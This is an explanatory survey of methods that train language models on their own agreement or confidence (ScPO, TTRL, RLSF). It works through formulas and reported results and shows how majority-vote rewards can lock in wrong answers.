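# Training language models on their own consistent preferences when answers cannot be checked

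## Training on a model's own agreement: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it first on a large body of text and then on feedback. A person, an answer key or an automatic test marks some of its responses as better than others, and training makes the better ones more probable. This feedback is expensive, and for many questions it isn't available. Several research groups have therefore tried to get feedback from the model itself. They sample several answers to the same question and train the model towards the answers that agree with each other. This agreement is usually called self-consistency.

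Researchers first developed the approach on mathematics and logic puzzles. Whether it also works for programs, advice or stories depends first on what it means for two such answers to agree.

### Eight answers to two requests

Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount, and a model is asked eight times for the original price. It will write eight different passages of working. Suppose five of them end in 50, which is right, two end in 48 (the mistake is to add 20% back onto the sale price) and one ends in 32. Agreement is easy to define here because a short program can discard the working and count how many final numbers match, which in this case is five of the eight. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also drew eight answers per problem in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, when they trained a model on its own agreement using school and competition mathematics.

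If we ask the same model for a short story eight times, no two texts will match word for word and there will be no final line to extract, but the stories may still be very similar. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using bare requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At those average rates, about four in a batch of eight would include a lighthouse and about two would include a character called Elias.

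Whether such stories agree depends on what one compares. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and collected 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman tells him to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. None resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. The 50 "second left" versions share a plot turn but differ in wording, so they agree only if someone decides to count the plot turn and ignore the wording.

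Software can compare whole texts instead. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists serves as the similarity of the texts. An earlier study of repetitive model writing treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed 0.8. Part of the measured similarity therefore comes from the shared prompt, but not all of it, because the earlier study's own same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

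### From samples to a training signal

For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

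A setting called temperature controls how random the model's sampling is. Prasad and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and drew eight additional answers at 1.2 when they needed more variety.

One way to turn samples into training data is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked as better. Normally a human rater does the marking. Prasad and colleagues let the model's own votes do it. If $V(y)$ is the number of sampled responses that share $y$'s final answer, the pair is

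$$y^+ = \arg\max_y V(y), \qquad y^- = \arg\min_y V(y)$$

For the shirt, $y^+$ is one of the five responses ending in 50 and $y^-$ is the one ending in 32.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a training loss that consumes such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined it as the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)]\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

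Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The difference $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more probable a response is under the model than under the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference counts. The loss falls when this measure rises for the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

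Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, skips the pairs and scores every sample. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO uses the average reward of the group of samples instead. If the $G$ responses to one question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

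$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the rest. Because a response's score depends entirely on its peers, GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than older methods, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

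*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives matching formulas for the reward with and without a gold label, which is an answer from a trusted outside source such as an answer key. With a gold label $a$, the reward is 1 if the response's final answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. Without one, the developer replaces $a$ with a pseudo-label $a^*$, typically the majority answer among the model's own samples, and gives a reward of 1 for matching it. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

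When the majority answer is right, using it in place of the gold label changes nothing. In the shirt example, the five responses ending in 50 get an advantage of about +0.77 under either label, and the other three get −1.29. But suppose the model had made the discount mistake more often, giving five answers of 48, two of 50 and one of 32. The gold label would give the two correct responses +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The pseudo-label would give the five responses of 48 an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29, so training would make the correct answer less likely. If all eight answers agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

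### The penalty for drifting

Most of these methods also restrain how far training can move the model. The standard objective, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. A large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the reference. DPO has this penalty built in, since its loss follows from the same objective, and *DeepSeekMath* adds the term directly to the GRPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on, and because without a restraint the model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

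The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model starts with a 62.5% chance of answering 50, and 50 earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With $\beta = 2$ the chance of answering 50 rises to 73%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ to 92%. The same arithmetic applies if the favoured answer is 48, because the penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting probabilities but doesn't affect which answer it moves towards.

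Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with software tools, does so to let the model explore more freely. That seems reasonable when the reward comes from an answer key. It looks riskier when the reward comes from the model's own majority answer, because then the penalty may be the only part of the objective that does not reward agreement. Even when a recipe keeps the penalty, the reference model can change. Prasad and colleagues train in rounds, and each round uses the latest model as its reference.

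### Three conditions inside "checkable"

Researchers usually sort tasks into two bins. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) is typical: a task is verifiable when one can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* is more careful and splits verifiability into five properties. The first is that everyone agrees what good solutions are; others concern the speed and noise of checking. For training on agreement a different split is more useful. It separates whether an answer key exists, whether two answers can be compared for sameness, and whether there is one right answer. Roughly:

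| Task | Answer key? | Comparable for sameness? | One right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Often | Yes, by the final number | Yes |
| Code | Sometimes, as a set of tests | Poorly as text, better by what the program does | One behaviour if the specification is complete, many programs |
| Translation | Reference translations for some texts | Roughly, by meaning | No, several good ones |
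| Moral advice | No | Often for the recommendation, less so for the reasons | Disputed |
| Fiction | No | Only in chosen respects, such as plot | No |

Agreement is meant to replace the answer key, so the lack of one doesn't count against the method. Whether the method works depends on the other two conditions.

A method can count agreement only if it can tell whether two answers match. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a limit on every reward built from agreement. Mathematics has clear answer formats, but many general tasks lack both a way to extract an answer and a rule for matching two of them. Engineering can partly overcome this limit. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) obtained votes from free-form answers to factual questions by finding stretches of text that responses shared and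 counting how many responses contained each. This works when the answer is a name or a date somewhere in a sentence, but it would do little for the policeman's directions.

Majority voting relies on each question having a single right answer. When several answers are correct, they split the vote, and *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong answer can then win. For example, if a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over four valid answers, and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%, each valid answer gets 15% of the vote and the wrong one wins. Drawing more samples makes this outcome more certain. The paper's real cases come from causal reasoning, where a question might ask for any set of variables that removes the bias from an estimated effect. Among 576 batches that contained at least one valid answer,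 an invalid answer won outright in 39%.

The same study shows that a task can lack a single right answer and still be easy to check. A program can test any proposed set of variables against the causal graph without an answer key. An answer key can even be misleading here. Of 21 valid answers that the study's checker selected in an audited sample, 11 differed from the one the benchmark listed.

Code is a milder case of the same thing. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) counts code with a complete specification as fully verifiable, like arithmetic, but only if programs that compute the same function are treated as the same answer. Two correct programs may differ in variable names, layout and even algorithm. If the specification is ambiguous, the task has a fixed answer only once someone supplies the missing context. Majumdar puts creative writing and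 open-ended advice in a separate class, where no added context would determine a single correct output because correctness depends on the reader.

Moral advice may be the riskiest case in the table. If we ask a model eight times whether to tell a friend about her partner's affair, "tell her" might win seven to one. The votes are as easy to count as they were for the shirt, but it is much less clear what they are evidence of, and there is no answer key that would expose a mistake.

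### Consistency as a general function

Voting is one member of a larger family. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency, give a general definition. Take inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and let the model produce an output $y_i$ for each. A consistency function $\phi$ looks at all of them together and returns a higher number the better they fit. The aim is to make its expected value large:

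$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1), \dots, y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\left[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\right]$$

Ordinary training scores each response separately, whereas $\phi$ scores a relation between responses. To recover the shirt example, let all eight inputs be the same question and let $\phi$ reward matching final numbers. The inputs may also differ. They could be two phrasings of one question, or one question from two users with opposite opinions, and $\phi$ would then penalise an answer that shifts with the phrasing or the user. (Pres and colleagues call all of this self-consistency. Work on voting keeps the word for repeated answers to one question.)

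In all those cases $\phi$ compares answers with answers, which Pres and colleagues call the instance level. At what they call the meta level, one of the outputs is about the others: a description of the model's behaviour, or a verdict on one of its responses. In their simplest case of self-judging, the model writes a response $y$ and then, when asked, gives it a score $y_{\text{meta}}$. The consistency function is

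$$\phi = y_{\text{meta}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

so training makes a response more probable in proportion to the model's own score for it.

The difference is large for the short story. Agreement among answers favours whatever the eight stories have in common, including the lighthouse. Agreement between answers and judgments doesn't require the stories to be alike, so if the model scored the one story without a lighthouse highest, training would favour that one. But this method depends entirely on the model's judgment. Pres and colleagues note that it can improve a model only if good responses are easier to recognise than to write. Prasad and colleagues chose votes over self-judging because earlier work had found models poor at assessing their own solutions to hard problems. Both kinds of agreement can also fail together, since a model that usually answers 48 may approve of 48 when asked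 to check it.

Neither kind is safe as the sole aim of training. A model that answers 50 to every arithmetic question agrees with itself perfectly, and so does one that returns the same lighthouse story to every request. Pres and colleagues' own example is a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues want developers to optimise consistency together with an outside objective $\mathcal{L}$, for instance by maximising

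$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. They allow $\mathcal{L}$ to be ordinary training on correct examples, or merely the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Those are very different safeguards. Either one makes it costly to answer 50 to everything, but only the correct examples contain any information about which answers are right. A model that starts out favouring 48 can satisfy the drift penalty and the consistency function at once by continuing to answer 48.

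## Preferring the majority answer on problems with one right answer

Arithmetic and logic puzzles have only one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), which Prasad and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in 2025, is a training method for such problems. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) had used a simpler method, which sampled several passages of reasoning per question, kept those that ended in the majority answer, and trained the model to imitate them. ScPO also gives the model a response to avoid and takes the majority's margin into account.

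### From problems to preference pairs

ScPO starts from problems without answers. Prasad and colleagues used two standard datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), with about 6,700 training questions each. They generated more by showing Llama-3 Instruct 8B, a small model from 2024, four existing questions and asking for a new one of similar difficulty. The model doesn't have to supply the answer, so it can write more varied problems, though some of them are unanswerable.

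The current model, $M_t$, answers each problem $k$ times, with $k = 8$ on both datasets. The prompt for GSM8K tells it to put the final number on a new line after four hash marks, so that a short program, $\text{ans}(\cdot)$, can pull the number out. The vote for a response $y$ is the number of samples that share its final answer:

$$V(y) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{ans}(y_m) = \text{ans}(y)\big)$$

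The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

ScPO then keeps a problem only if its most common answer has at least $\tau$ votes, which also removes many of the unanswerable problems. In the first round, $\tau$ is $0.5k$, or four votes of eight. For each remaining problem, ScPO takes a response with the most common answer as $y^+$ and one with the least common answer as $y^-$, choosing at random when several responses share an answer.

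In the shirt problem, 50 gets five votes, 48 gets two and 32 gets one, so the top answer clears the threshold. ScPO pairs a response ending in 50 with the one ending in 32 and doesn't use the two ending in 48.

If the votes for 48 and 50 were swapped, ScPO would prefer 48 to 32, and the correct answer, 50, would not be in the pair. GRPO with a majority pseudo-label would directly make the two correct responses less likely. ScPO would leave those responses out and train the model to favour one wrong answer over another, which is a milder mistake.

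A higher threshold leaves fewer preference pairs, but better ones. Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold on MATH and used the gold answers, for this analysis only, to measure how much more often the preferred response was correct than the rejected one.

| Threshold | Pairs | Accuracy gap within pairs | Test accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1k$ | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| $0.3k$ | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
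| $0.5k$ | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| $0.7k$ | 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

The strictest threshold gave the cleanest pairs and the worst model, probably because 700 pairs are too few to train on.

### The weighted loss

A pair from a 5–2–1 split deserves more trust than one from a 4–3–1 split. ScPO expresses this through a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

For the shirt it is $(5 - 1)/8 = 0.5$. If seven responses had agreed against one, it would be 0.75. If the votes were tied at four each, it would be 0 and the pair would have no effect. The full loss for one pair is

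$$-w(x)\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{M_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{M_t(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{\alpha\, w(x)}{|y^+|} \log M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $M_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $M_t$ is the model at the start of the round. $M_\theta$ and $M_t$ replace $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the DPO loss, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in that loss. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. In the second term, $|y^+|$ is the length of the preferred response in tokens, and $\alpha$, set to 1, is the term's weight.

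The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by $w(x)$. When training begins, $M_\theta$ and $M_t$ are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the DPO loss is 0.69. The shirt problem's weight of 0.5 halves this to 0.35. Suppose training then raises the log probability of the response ending in 50 by 1 and lowers that of the one ending in 32 by 1. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the weighted loss falls to 0.16.

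The second term rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high absolute probability. The DPO loss alone depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which trained on gold answers and supplied the unweighted form of this loss, found that plain DPO made the preferred responses less likely on GSM8K. When the same study trained a model only to imitate preferred responses, the rejected ones also became more likely, which may be why ScPO does better than its predecessor.

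Vote-based weighting helps. After one round of training, the model reached 61.03% on GSM8K with the vote-based weights and 58.53% with every weight set to 1. By the second round, the difference had shrunk to 1.3 points.

The model trained in the first round is $M_1$, and the cycle repeats with new samples, new votes and a new reference. $M_1$'s answers agree with each other more often than $M_0$'s did, so Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to $0.7k$ on GSM8K and $0.6k$ on MATH. Under the GSM8K setting, the majority answer needs six of eight votes, so the shirt problem's five would no longer be enough.

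### What two rounds achieved

Prasad and colleagues compared ScPO with three alternatives, all starting from the base version of Llama-3 8B. The first trains the model to imitate majority answers, as the 2022 forerunner did. The second uses an external reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to choose the best and worst of each batch. The third uses gold labels to choose pairs. The figures are the percentage of test problems solved with a single answer, generated by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token).

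| Training signal | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.17 | 41.17 | 14.46 | 14.46 |
| External reward model | 48.67 | 50.11 | 18.06 | 18.08 |
| Imitation of majority answers | 53.53 | 56.71 | 16.78 | 16.96 |
| ScPO | 61.03 | 63.91 | 17.36 | 19.72 |
| Gold labels | 61.41 | 64.29 | 18.64 | 20.32 |
| Gold labels plus ScPO on unlabelled problems | 63.61 | 66.64 | 19.88 | 20.48 |

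On GSM8K, ScPO ends 0.38 points behind training with gold labels. The first round brought 19.86 points of the 22.74-point gain, according to Prasad and colleagues' table, although at one point they credit the whole gain to a single round.

This is a strong result, but ScPO trained on thousands of extra problems that the gold-label baseline didn't have. When Prasad and colleagues added such problems to the gold-labelled ones, the lead over ScPO grew to 2.73 points. For each of the two mathematics datasets, the team also used about 800 labelled development problems to choose the threshold and the model checkpoint, although ScPO's loss used no gold answers. A developer with no labels would have to make those choices some other way.

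Every method had weaker results on MATH. Only about 600 of the 6,700 original problems gave ScPO a usable pair in the first round, because the model's answers to hard questions rarely agreed. ScPO again came close to training with gold labels, but gold labels themselves added only six points. After one round, ScPO was slightly behind training with the reward model. Prasad and colleagues point out that this reward model was trained on examples from both datasets' training sets.

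ZebraLogic removes that advantage. It consists of 1,000 logic grid puzzles in which a solver must work out, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. The solutions are not public, so Prasad and colleagues trained on the test puzzles without answers and on rephrased versions of them. Starting from Llama-3 Instruct 8B, ScPO raised the share of puzzles solved from 11.6% to 17.0% after one round and 18.1% after two, just above the 17.2% of a Llama-3 model almost nine times as large. Training on pairs chosen by the reward model gave 11.3%, slightly below the starting model. Most of ScPO's gain came from easy puzzles, where the share solved rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4% to 2.5% in the first round and stayed there in the second.

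The training seems mainly to give the model's single answers the accuracy gains that voting provides. After two rounds on GSM8K, the model's greedy answer was right 63.91% of the time, whereas the starting model reached 51.80% with an eight-way vote (58.80% in the paper's appendix). Voting still helped the trained model, but its voted accuracy stopped improving after the first round, at about 71%. A third round added only 0.3 points to its greedy accuracy.

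### The vote as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the same vote without building pairs. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark, without their answers, and then tested them on those same questions. The model writes 64 responses to a question. A program extracts the final answers $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{64}$, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label $a^*$. The reward for response $i$ is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else:

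$$r_i = \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = a^*)$$

GRPO then trains on 32 of the 64. The current model produces the pseudo-labels, so they can improve during training, whereas ScPO keeps the same pairs for a whole round.

TTRL neither requires a minimum number of votes for the top answer nor weights questions by that number, and GRPO gives each response with the top answer a larger advantage when fewer responses agree. In a batch of eight, each of those responses gets an advantage of +0.77 if the top answer has five votes and +1.73 if it has two. ScPO would discard the two-vote question in its first round on GSM8K or MATH.

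The gains in mathematics were still large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. On the MATH problems, TTRL did nearly as well as training on the same questions with correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

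Rewarding agreement with the majority answer works on AIME even though that answer was right only 37% of the time at the outset. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of them. When the majority answer was wrong, most responses were wrong too but differed from it, so they earned 0, just as they would have with a gold label. Overall, 92% of the rewards matched those a gold label would have given.

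That figure makes the method look better than it is, though. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and just two of them match. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but these lucky hits discourage wrong answers without identifying the right one. The only positive rewards go to the two matching answers, so the model learns to give a wrong answer more often.

Some of the improvement may not come from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems, a lower share than the 32.5% it solved at the second-hardest level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. It looks as if the model had often written more than it needed to and learned,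 among other things, to state an answer and stop. On the hardest level, accuracy rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Results are less impressive on questions outside the training set. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on eight other benchmarks, including science and code. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 27.7% before this training, 34.5% after training with TTRL and 40.9% after training with gold labels. Across the four models, TTRL produced between half and two thirds of the improvement that gold labels did.

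Several groups have tried to refine the majority vote. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats every answer in the batch as a possible label and weights it by its share of the vote. If even the top answer has very few votes, the method penalises all the responses. The paper reports an average of 51.0% on Qwen3-4B-Base, against 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for training with gold labels. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same starting model, with similar training problems but different benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 26.2% and TTRL 27.0%. It is therefore unclear how much this refinement helps.

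Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to ScPO's weighting in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They apply DPO continuously to fresh pairs and make the update more cautious when the top answer has a small share of the vote. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this adjustment raised accuracy on AMC, another school competition, from 42.0% to 45.8%, and on MATH from 72.3% to 73.3%. They caution that although a small vote share means the majority might change if one sampled again, a large share doesn't show that the majority is right.

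### Ranking responses by confidence

Votes are an indirect measure of how strongly a model favours an answer. Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) measures this from the model's probabilities instead. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generate ten responses per question. Each response starts with a different one of the model's ten most likely first tokens, and the model continues greedily from there.

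The score depends only on the tokens of the final answer. If the answer is $M$ tokens long, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at its $i$-th position, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\right)$$

If the model gives its first-choice token a probability of 0.9 and its second 0.05, the gap is 0.85. If the two have 0.4 and 0.35, the gap is 0.05, and the model is close to undecided. Van Niekerk and colleagues prefer the gap to the first token's probability alone because the second token can be close behind even when that probability is fairly high. A probability of 0.5 indicates much less confidence if the second token has 0.45 than if it has 0.05.

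They then rank the ten responses by $c$ and form pairs in which the higher-ranked response is preferred. These pairs can serve as training data for DPO directly, or for a reward model that then guides PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO.

Confidence and votes can favor different answers. In the shirt problem, five responses might end in 50 with a gap of 0.6 and two in 48 with a gap of 0.9. ScPO would prefer a response ending in 50, while RLSF would prefer one ending in 48. RLSF can also rank ten responses that all give different answers, or all give the same one, which a vote cannot do.

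The evidence is more mixed for RLSF than for ScPO. With PPO, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 53.67% to 58.62% on GSM8K, about the same score as generating ten responses and keeping the most confident one. On an easier arithmetic set, it fell from 79.44% to 78.06%. With DPO, its scores fell on both sets. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Phi-2, a small model, improved from 54.46% to 61.13% with PPO and to 59.79% with DPO.

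Another aim was calibration, meaning that a model should be right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. PPO reduced Phi-2's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.1 to 19.6 points, but DPO increased it to 30.9. For Gemma 2 2B, which was better calibrated to begin with, PPO slightly increased the gap on both arithmetic sets.

The basic weakness is that a model can remain confidently wrong after training. One of those everyday questions asks what you gain by thinking hard about a new subject. Before training, the model gave "fatigue" a probability of 99.3% and the correct choice, "knowledge", 0.4%. After training it still answered "fatigue", though with a probability of 71.2%. Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce the error when a model is confidently wrong.

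RLSF is one of several methods that reward confidence. Others, such as RENT, score the model's certainty over the whole response rather than only the answer. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, 11 of 30 RENT runs broke down before the end of training, against 3 of 30 for TTRL, although voting rewards also tend to fail in longer training. Labels can make confidence safer to use. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) first sorts responses into right and wrong with gold answers, then uses confidence to select the pairs with the largest difference. This gives up the main attraction of rewarding confidence, which is that it needs no labels.

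### Every method has to find the answer first

ScPO and TTRL can count votes only if a program can extract the final answers and match them. *Semantic Voting* (2025) therefore describes majority voting as strictly limited to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice.

Exact matching was already difficult on ZebraLogic, where the answer is a table of names and attributes and two responses agree only if every cell is the same. Such matches are rare, so Prasad and colleagues doubled the number of samples to 16 and lowered the first-round threshold to two votes. A response with one wrong cell got no credit for the rest. A longer answer, such as a paragraph of advice, would almost never match another exactly, so each response would have one vote.

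RLSF scores each response separately, so it doesn't need the matching rule, but it still has to locate the answer. Van Niekerk and colleagues append "So the answer is" to the response, let the model complete the sentence, and search the original response for the completion. This works when the answer is the price of a shirt, but a story about a lighthouse keeper has no such answer to find. Measuring confidence over the whole story instead would reward the most predictable wording. Van Niekerk and colleagues leave creative and technical writing to future research.

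For tasks like summarisation, where a final answer cannot easily be extracted, Prasad and colleagues suggest replacing the vote with universal self-consistency, in which a language model reads all the responses and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Their method accepts any measure of consistency, though they did not test this one. Universal self-consistency would supply a preferred response, but not the vote counts that ScPO uses to discard doubtful problems and weight the remaining pairs.

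## When agreement is evidence of correctness, and why training on it can collapse

A vote count is a fact about the model, since it records how often the model gives each answer. Methods such as ScPO and TTRL treat it as evidence about which answer is right. That step relies on four premises:

1. A program can tell whether two answers are the same.
2. Wrong answers scatter, while correct answers coincide.
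3. The model's most common answer is therefore usually right.
4. Training on the vote does not break the link between votes and truth.

Matching equivalent answers can fail even in mathematics. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science. Correct answers to the same problem can differ in rounding or form. If a program counts 0.33 and 1/3 as different answers, it splits the correct answer's votes, and a wrong answer can receive more votes than either form. The other premises matter even when matching works perfectly.

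### Why votes can point to the truth

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose $n$ jurors choose between two answers, each juror is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) computes the chance of a correct majority by adding up the outcomes in which most jurors are right. If $n$ is odd and $j$ is the number of jurors who are wrong, that sum is

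$$P_n = \sum_{j=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{j} (1-p)^j\, p^{n-j}$$

The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as $n$ grows if $p$ is above one half. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of nine jurors is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 jurors about 98%. With $p = 0.4$, the figures are 27% and 2%.

Sampling a model eight times is more like asking one juror eight times. The draws are independent, but they all come from the same distribution, and $p$ is the model's chance of getting this particular question right, which need not exceed one half.

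When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over twenty mistakes, the correct answer wins easily. But some mistakes, such as answering 48 in the shirt problem, are much more likely than others. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if one wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that voting selects the right one approaches zero as the number of votes grows.

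Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, with the other 25% spread over many answers. In a vote among eight samples, the wrong answer beats the right one about 49% of the time, the right one wins about 36% of the time, and they tie otherwise. With 1,000 samples, the right answer wins only about 3% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues separate the two sources of error in this example. Sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples will not correct it. They add that a developer generally cannot detect that the most likely answer is wrong without outside information.

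### How often the favourite is wrong

On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with majority votes on 198 difficult science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few problems rose by as much as 66 or 70 points.

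The worst-affected problem lost 47 points. A loss of this size would be expected if the model gave the right answer almost half the time but gave one wrong answer slightly more often, because a vote over many samples would then almost always choose the wrong answer.

Generating more responses from the same model does little to correct such mistakes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a model produced eight further responses, which could override the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. With a threshold of five or six, this rarely changed a result, and with seven or eight it never did. Executing programs worked better, correcting more wrong majorities than it overturned correct ones at every threshold. A second model also helped if it was more accurate than the first. The errors seem to come from the model itself, so asking it again mostly reproduces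 them.

### How training sharpens a preference

So far the model has stayed fixed. Training on the vote changes the distribution that produces the next vote, and He and colleagues worked out what follows. Let $p$ be the current probability of the majority answer, let matching it earn a reward of 1, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the current model. If training reached the exact solution of this penalised objective, the new probability would be

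$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is about 7.4. For the model that starts at 40% wrong and 35% right, and a vote large enough to pick the wrong answer every time, the results are:

| | Wrong favourite | Right answer | Other answers | Rewards that match the gold label |
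|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| After one full update | 83% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| After two | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

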